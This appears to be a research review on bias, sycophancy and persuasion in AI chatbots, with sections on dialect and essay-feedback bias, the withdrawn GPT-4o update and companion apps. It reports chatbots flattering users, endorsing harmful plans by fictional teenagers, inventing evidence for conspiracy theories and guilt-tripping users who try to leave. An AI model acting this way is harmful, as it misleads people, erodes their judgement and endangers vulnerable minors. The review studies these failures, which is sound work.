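The choice of feature also affects the result. A name may suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity, while few users state their race when asking for help with homework. Task and language can also change the result, so a test of one task in one language may miss stereotyping. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) scored how closely models' output followed gender stereotypes. In English, the scores were about 0 for news writing, 0.1 to 0.4 for stories and 0.5 to 0.8 for a more explicit task. In Chinese, they ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 across tasks.

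### Dialect and race

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models attributed more negative traits, such as laziness, to writers of African American English than to writers of standard English. When the researchers stated a person's race outright, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave favourable descriptions. Safety training seemed to have reduced open prejudice but not prejudice against the dialect.

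*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the somewhat newer models Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version expressing the same intent. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness.

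When the tweets were rated one at a time, all three models rated those in standard English more favourably, mostly by a small to moderate amount. One of the largest gaps was in ratings of how articulate a tweet seemed, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences (0.5 counts as a medium effect). The gap in ratings of determination was negligible.

The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. A teacher who asks a chatbot to rank two pupils' personal statements is requesting this kind of comparison, so tests that score one text at a time may understate the bias.

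Naming the dialect did not help either, and in side-by-side ratings it increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that safety training suppresses open bias less reliably than the 2024 study implied. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because labelling a tweet's dialect differs from stating a person's race.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this training narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others. The results were inconsistent when it compared tweets directly. All three models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's leading chatbots.

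The other recent test, by Haq and Saldías, examined how models answer users rather than how they judge them. It collected more than 24,000 responses from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In some requests the user stated an identity, and in others a dialect implied it. The models refused more often when the user stated a Black identity. Dialect reduced refusals to almost none, but the answers were more negative than those to standard English, especially on politics and religion. The test used a single constructed instruction for each dialect, so the results may not hold for the way people really write.

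Haq and Saldías also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate and more likely to be condescending when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. A child's spelling might give a model similar cues, but the experiment did not test this.

### Feedback on pupils' essays

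The most direct evidence about schoolwork comes from *Marked Pedagogies* by Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026). They asked four models to comment, as an English teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They kept each essay the same but changed one sentence about the pupil, for example from "The student is White" to "The student is Hispanic / Latino". Other versions mentioned gender, motivation, achievement, a learning disability or status as an English learner.

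Tan and colleagues then identified the words that were significantly more common in one version than in the other. Feedback for pupils described by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. In earlier research, white American teachers showed a similar pattern with minority pupils, partly because they feared appearing racist.

Pupils have little reason to complain about such feedback, because it is pleasant to receive. But a 13-year-old who hears that a weak argument is wonderful probably loses a chance to improve it. The study analysed only the comments and did not follow pupils to see whether their writing suffered.

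Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than stated labels, so schools can avoid much of the problem by keeping ethnicity out of the prompt. Disability and language status are harder cases, because a good teacher might well use that information, for instance to explain an idiom, without lowering the standard of criticism. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama, all now old.

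The amount of training data can affect whether automatic grading is biased. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined systems that score middle-school science answers. It found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of their responses per question, but possible problems with only about 200.

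### Health advice by race and gender

Results for medical advice are mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from under-represented racial groups. Another found no significant racial difference in the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses. Both findings could be correct, since a model may diagnose patients of different races equally well and still recommend different care.

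*Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 for bias using 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia. The researchers rewrote each patient as a man or a woman living with a male or female partner, which gave 120 versions, and had GPT-4 rate each version three times. GPT-4 gave men a lower score for mental quality of life than women (12.8 against 15.1) but rated their eating disorder symptoms as equally severe. Sexual orientation made no significant difference.

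The quality-of-life result is weak evidence. It was the only significant result among six main tests, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result even with no bias. The patients lived with partners, so the findings may not apply to a 14-year-old living with parents.

Larger models are not necessarily less biased. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* tested word associations in medical settings, using a scale on which 0 means no bias. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and GPT-4o 0.45, while a very small Qwen model scored 0.22. This may be because larger models learn more of the associations in their training text, including stereotypes.

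### Political slant

Researchers could test for political slant with matched pairs by asking a chatbot to write the same speech for two parties, or to give the main criticisms of two politicians. The results are harder to interpret than those of dialect tests because the politicians may have done different things, and criticizing an honest politician as much as a corrupt one would itself be a kind of slant.

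Published failure rates can also combine slant with other faults, as Forum AI's 90% figure for election answers does. Such a rate does not show how many answers favoured one side. Haq and Saldías found more negative answers for dialect users, but this does not measure partisanship either, since a negative tone can be directed at any party.

### How models portray teenagers

For *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI* (2024), Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues gave language models 15 openings, such as "At the party, the teenager…", and collected 15 continuations of each. About 30% of the English continuations described social problems, and roughly half of those involved violence. American teenagers who completed the same sentences wrote mostly about school, friends and other ordinary parts of life, and fewer than 4% of their endings described social problems.

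News coverage is a likely cause, since many of the continuations imitated newspaper articles and the news has long over-represented teenagers in stories about crime and drugs. Only 13% of a Nepali model's continuations involved social problems, but that was still far above the actual rate among teenagers in Nepal, which is under 1%.

The English models were GPT-2 and Llama 2, without the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a University of Washington article (2025), Wolfe said that newer models were less explicitly toxic but that the underlying associations could still influence their answers.

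Later research supports that concern for some groups. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) asked models to rate girls of different races on traits such as innocence, maturity and the need for protection. It also included neutral traits such as kindness, to check whether a model simply rated one group higher on everything. According to Princeton CITP's *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, often depicted Black girls as older, more sexual and more culpable than white girls. GPT-4o did so even though it could define this bias correctly when asked.

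Stereotypes can also be flattering. Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) generated 160 college application essays with two OpenAI models. When the prompt mentioned a marginalised gender identity, the essay was more often about overcoming prejudice or helping others in the same group. An applicant who wanted to write about astronomy might get an essay about discrimination instead.

Wolfe and colleagues cite research that found younger teenagers' belief in stereotypes about their age group contributed to behavioural problems. Chatbots could plausibly strengthen such beliefs, but these studies of AI output did not test whether reading it changed how teenagers saw themselves.

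### Eating, weight and appearance

Eating disorders affect people of every sex, ethnicity and body size, and men account for an estimated 10% to 25% of anorexia and bulimia cases. The 15 specialists interviewed for *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) worried that AI would reinforce the stereotype that patients are thin, white, young, affluent and female. A boy or a heavier girl might then not recognise the illness, and a chatbot might praise weight loss that is a symptom. The interviews did not measure how often chatbots do this.

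*How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT and Claude replied to ten fictional children aged 10 to 15. The children were curious about weight or diet, unhappy with their looks, or showing signs of an eating disorder. The researchers ran each child's script once through each chatbot.

Much of the advice was sensible. The chatbots discouraged crash dieting, told the children that bodies vary and suggested talking to trusted adults or health professionals. But they often treated weight control as part of being healthy, even in answers about other topics. Advice to get enough sleep, for example, came with the warning that tiredness can lead to "poor food choices". The chatbots also rarely asked for more information, so they could not tell whether a child was curious or ill.

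This framing favours one type of body without mentioning any group, so a matched-pair test could miss it if every child received the same advice. The study covered only 20 conversations, so it cannot show how common the problem is or whether boys and girls got different answers. The models also date from the winter of 2023–24. A more obvious failure came earlier in 2023, when a specialised chatbot from the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, gave users weight-loss advice. The chatbot was offline within the month, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Artificial intelligence tools offer harmful advice on eating disorders* (2023).

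Evidence that generative AI affects young people's body image is correlational. Nagata and colleagues cite a Mexican study in which young people who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, and a study of 600 Pakistani students that linked exposure to AI-generated content with lower self-esteem and body satisfaction. Young people who already dislike their appearance may seek out such content. Neither study isolates the effect of stereotypes in a chatbot's replies.

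### What would an unbiased answer be?

One standard, counterfactual fairness, requires a model to give the same answer when only the person's group changes. It suits essay feedback, because the quality of an argument does not depend on who wrote it. It works less well when the group is relevant to the question. One specialist in *From Symptoms to Systems* pointed out that a doughnut may be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

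Some people think a model's portrayals of groups should match real frequencies. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, made the patient Black 97% of the time. The disease is more common among Black Americans, so it is accurate for them to make up a larger share of patients than of the population. But if a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up an eighth of the population, that group accounts for only 30% of cases, far less than 97%.

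A model can exaggerate in this way even if its estimates of the frequencies are correct. If 80% of patients with a disorder are women and the model always describes the most likely patient, every patient it describes will be a woman. Matching the true proportions would correct this, but a boy looking for a case like his own would still find one in only a fifth of the descriptions. Showing more boys would help him recognise the illness, but it would give a less accurate picture of who usually has it.

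People also differ in how they want AI to portray them, and accuracy alone does not resolve those differences. In Wolfe and colleagues' study, American teenagers wanted AI to show how varied teenagers are, while those in Nepal wanted it to emphasise their good qualities.

Advice raises the same difficulty. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested models on personal dilemmas in several languages, both with and without naming the user's country. In one dilemma, a student hates the degree course that their parents chose and went into debt to fund. Giving everyone the same advice may impose one culture's view of family duty, but adjusting it by country assumes that the student shares the majority's view. A chatbot could partly avoid these problems by asking what the student thinks they owe their parents, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give the answer.

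## Excessive agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. It can make a chatbot wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right, because the user has hinted at the answer they expect. It also distorts advice, for example when a chatbot tells someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

### What counts as sycophancy

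Politeness is a matter of wording. A chatbot can politely point out the faulty step in a pupil's proof and still be clear that the proof fails. Empathy is a response to feelings, so a chatbot can acknowledge that a pupil is upset about a mark without agreeing that the teacher was unfair.

Agreement is fine when the user is right, so researchers test for excessive agreement by changing the user's stated opinion and keeping the facts the same. If a chatbot agrees with a pupil who says the answer to a problem is 12 and also with one who says the answer to the same problem is 15, its agreement doesn't depend on the arithmetic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used several tests of this kind. One checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it, and another whether it judges a piece of writing differently when the user claims to have written it.

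Replies to personal questions can't be checked against a list of correct answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al.) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that researchers rarely check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

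Suppose a 14-year-old writes, "My parents hate me." The chatbot has only the child's account, so it has no grounds to confirm or deny the claim. "I'm sure they love you" would be a terrible answer to a child whose parents mistreat them. A better reply would acknowledge the child's hurt and ask what happened and whether they feel safe at home.

### How preference training rewards agreement

Suppose that raters in preference training compare two equally good answers and 60% of the time choose the one that agrees more with the user. The developer fits a reward model whose scores reproduce such choices. In the usual version, the more agreeable answer's score is higher by the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose it, here ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

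The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The standard formula, which underlies *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), implies that ideal training changes the odds of the agreeable answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 98% of the time.

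A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. With β = 1, the same gap produces the agreeable answer 60% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose it, and with β = 0.5 the figure is 69%. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in the chatbot. The starting point matters too. A model that gave the agreeable answer only 10% of the time at first would end up at about 86% with β = 0.1. (Some papers define β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger training.)

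All these figures are illustrative. Real answers differ in many ways besides agreeableness, and real training only approximates the formula. Raters' preference for agreement also varies instead of staying at 60%. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined preference data from Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

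In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions on which the user had pushed towards an error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger pool made the selected reply more sycophantic where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions while increasing it on others.

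Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the misconception behind the question. They did not test this, but users who press the thumbs-up button in a chatbot app are rating answers to their own questions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

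According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It preliminarily concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the feature that saves information about the user also made sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

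Pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this "the wrong call", and promised to add such tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. User approval was poor evidence of safety here because it had helped cause the problem.

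### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across several kinds of question, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

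For a third set, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as deception, the reported endorsement rate was 47%. That rate excludes replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side in only 1,432 replies, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies.

The human comparison is also open to question. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University doubted whether highly rated online comments and expert replies were the right baseline. Cheng and colleagues, replying under the heading *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that any single baseline is imperfect but said the results held up against the judgments of paid online workers. Nobody knows how the models compare with a user's friends, who may also take the user's side.

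Three preregistered experiments tested the effects of such replies on 2,405 American adults with an average age of 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove of what they had done.

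| Experiment | Change in belief that one was right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human-like or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences between the two groups on a scale from 1 to 7. The effects were smaller in the live chat, but still considerable for one short conversation. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to either outcome. In messages to the other party in the dispute, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

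Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view.

The experiments measured beliefs and intentions immediately afterwards, so they do not show how many people went on to apologise. In the live chat, the researchers could not know who had been at fault, so a user who became surer of being right may have been right. The comparison chatbot criticised people, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

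### Replications and null results

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that difficulty by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Its longest study divided 1,364 American adults into four groups: one with a sycophantic chatbot, one with a neutral chatbot, one with a challenging chatbot and one with none. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

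By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But they did not spend less time with other people, and they were no less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, users who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users who talked to the neutral one.

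Blame differs from willingness to apologise, so this null result does not refute Cheng and colleagues. But it suggests that some of the difference they found came from the criticism in the comparison group.

Naveed and Fain's results support the same conclusion. They had 200 adults each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version did not significantly affect how often people changed their minds, but people whose version was told to put accuracy first were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions than those who used the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects. Naveed and Fain also cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

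The evidence on what users like is more consistent. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Naveed and Fain found that users rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But it was accurate 81.9% of the time under repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model.

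Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 adults discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a persistent banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

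### Harmful proposals from fictional teenagers

All these experiments recruited adults. The most direct evidence about minors comes from a small test in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025). Clark posed as three teenagers: a 15-year-old girl with depression, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each asked ten chatbots to support two harmful or unwise plans.

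Two of the chatbots were companions, two were general-purpose chatbots told to act as a therapist, two were therapist characters on a role-play service, and four were products sold for emotional support. Clark praised the chatbots for being helpful, pressed them to take a position and counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

| Proposal | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
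| Drop out of school to start a street mission | 4 |
| End her life, expressed indirectly | 3 |
| Go on a date with a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school for protection | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports that the ten chatbots endorsed a plan in 19 of 60 cases (32%). The rate was 58% for the two companion chatbots and 25% for the other eight. However, the study's tables list 20 endorsements, with eight rather than seven from the companion chatbots, which would make their rate 67%. By either count, no chatbot opposed all six plans.

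The plan to stay in the bedroom accounts for nearly half of the endorsements. The girl had said that her urges to harm herself eased when she was alone, which made the plan sound more reasonable than it was. Chatbots called the plan "mature" and "bold", and some offered to draft a letter to persuade her parents.

Several chatbots first raised concerns about a plan, then endorsed it when Clark pressed them, which is a typical sign of sycophancy. Other failures may have had a different cause. The three chatbots that supported the girl's indirect reference to suicide did not seem to recognise what it meant, and all ten responded firmly to explicit mentions of self-harm. Six never suggested that the boy tell an adult about the teacher's advances.

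In this pilot study, one researcher chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies. The figure for companion chatbots comes from only two products, one of which endorsed five of the six plans. Clark did not put the same plans to human therapists, though a competent one would almost certainly not have approved of the date. The results show that products available to teenagers could fail badly in 2025, but not how often real teenagers received such replies.

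### Newer models

Later models are still sycophantic, though some are less so. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to assess about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

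Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships that included this kind of pressure. It tested the models with the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things had changed too.

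Naveed and Fain found less encouraging results for GPT-5.4-mini. In one test, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. Neither study repeated Clark's scenarios or looked specifically at minors, so a lower rate among Claude's users does not show that a companion chatbot would now oppose a teenager's plan to drop out of school.

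### Support without flattery

The view that a distressed teenager needs validation more than correction has some merit. A young person who feels judged may stop talking, and people tend to benefit from feeling understood by those close to them. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults reported more emotional support from a sycophantic chatbot than from a neutral one.

But acknowledging a feeling does not require endorsing a plan. Clark argues that people often mistake psychotherapy for simple affirmation and overlook the authority that patients give a therapist. If a depressed girl gives a chatbot similar authority, a reply calling her isolation "mature" may keep her away from people who could help her.

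A chatbot trained simply to disagree more would dismiss true claims, such as a child's report of abuse, along with false ones. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreement only when the user's view is false. This requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, and they acknowledge that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement. For many personal questions, developers would also have no way of knowing whether the user's view was false.

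Cheng and colleagues found that warm and neutral wording had similar effects on people's judgments, so making a chatbot colder would probably not reduce the harm from sycophancy. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who want a friendly chatbot for teenagers would therefore need to test whether it still disagrees when it should.

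Less flattery did not appear to harm users much in the three-week study. People felt better right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, but over the three weeks their emotional well-being did not differ from that of people who used the neutral or even the challenging one. The participants were adults from the general population, however, and a teenager in crisis might react differently to being challenged.

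## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs or actions through communication. Manipulation does this by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgement. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which confirms what the user already thinks, a persuasive one moves the user towards a different view, sometimes one that an operator, advertiser or political campaign has chosen.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

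Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some say manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by triggering a habit. Others say it involves trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. It may also be pressure short of a threat, such as guilt or nagging, or influence that people don't know they are under.

An argument can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a charity's chatbot has ten true arguments for donating and picks the one most likely to move a particular user. This isn't necessarily manipulative, because the user can still weigh the argument, and good teachers also choose examples to suit their pupils. But the choice becomes trickery if it leaves a false impression, as when the chatbot describes one patient's recovery and omits that most patients did not recover. It is hidden influence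 if the user believes the chatbot is neutral.

A reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting does not seem manipulative, because the user can see what it is for and dismiss it. Yet it would count as manipulation under a strict version of the first view, because it offers no argument and works partly by interrupting a habit.

The hardest case is a companion chatbot telling the user it will be sad if they leave. From a friend, this could be an honest reason to stay. But there is no good evidence that chatbots feel sad, so the message encourages a false belief and uses guilt to keep the user in the chat. The same message could manipulate a seven-year-old, who may well believe it, but not an adult who enjoys role-play and reads it as fiction.

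### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. On average, persuasive conversations moved opinion 9.4 points further than a control condition with no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

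The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the user | 0.4 |

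The small effect of tailoring is surprising, given the concern about personalised propaganda. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either. In the much larger British study, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

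Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive, but their claims were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims themselves did not seem to help, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

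In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A few rounds of conversation shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-wing candidate, according to Nature Asia (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments did not test hidden persuasion.

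### Better than expert humans, for a while

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters included four world champions, and all were paid to research the issues in advance. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points.

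Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

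Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but none of these studies tested the effect of talking to the same persuasive chatbot every day.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the control group in one experiment and by 19.7 points in another. Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions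 but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's effect on what people do.

All these participants were paid. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot, and some would distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

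### Correcting and spreading conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims true and none false.

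It was unclear whether this would work for new rumours, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, with experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. Both times, a conversation with the model about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and worked better than a fact sheet. After the Trump shooting, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution while little was known. People who had discussed that shooting were also less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later, but the Kirk conversations did not significantly affect beliefs about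 a later attack on a church.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spread conspiracy theories as well as they correct them. The researchers recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the model as more informative and less adversarial when it promoted the theory.

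Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the reduction almost unchanged. The model could still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Immediately after a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

When Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Persuasive models do not automatically favour the truth, but developers can make them much harder to use for spreading falsehoods.

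### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their operators benefit when conversations last longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps and classified them by hand.

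In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others expressed hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

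The audit could not establish whether companies had designed these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clingy character without being instructed to, though an operator could still test for this and correct it.

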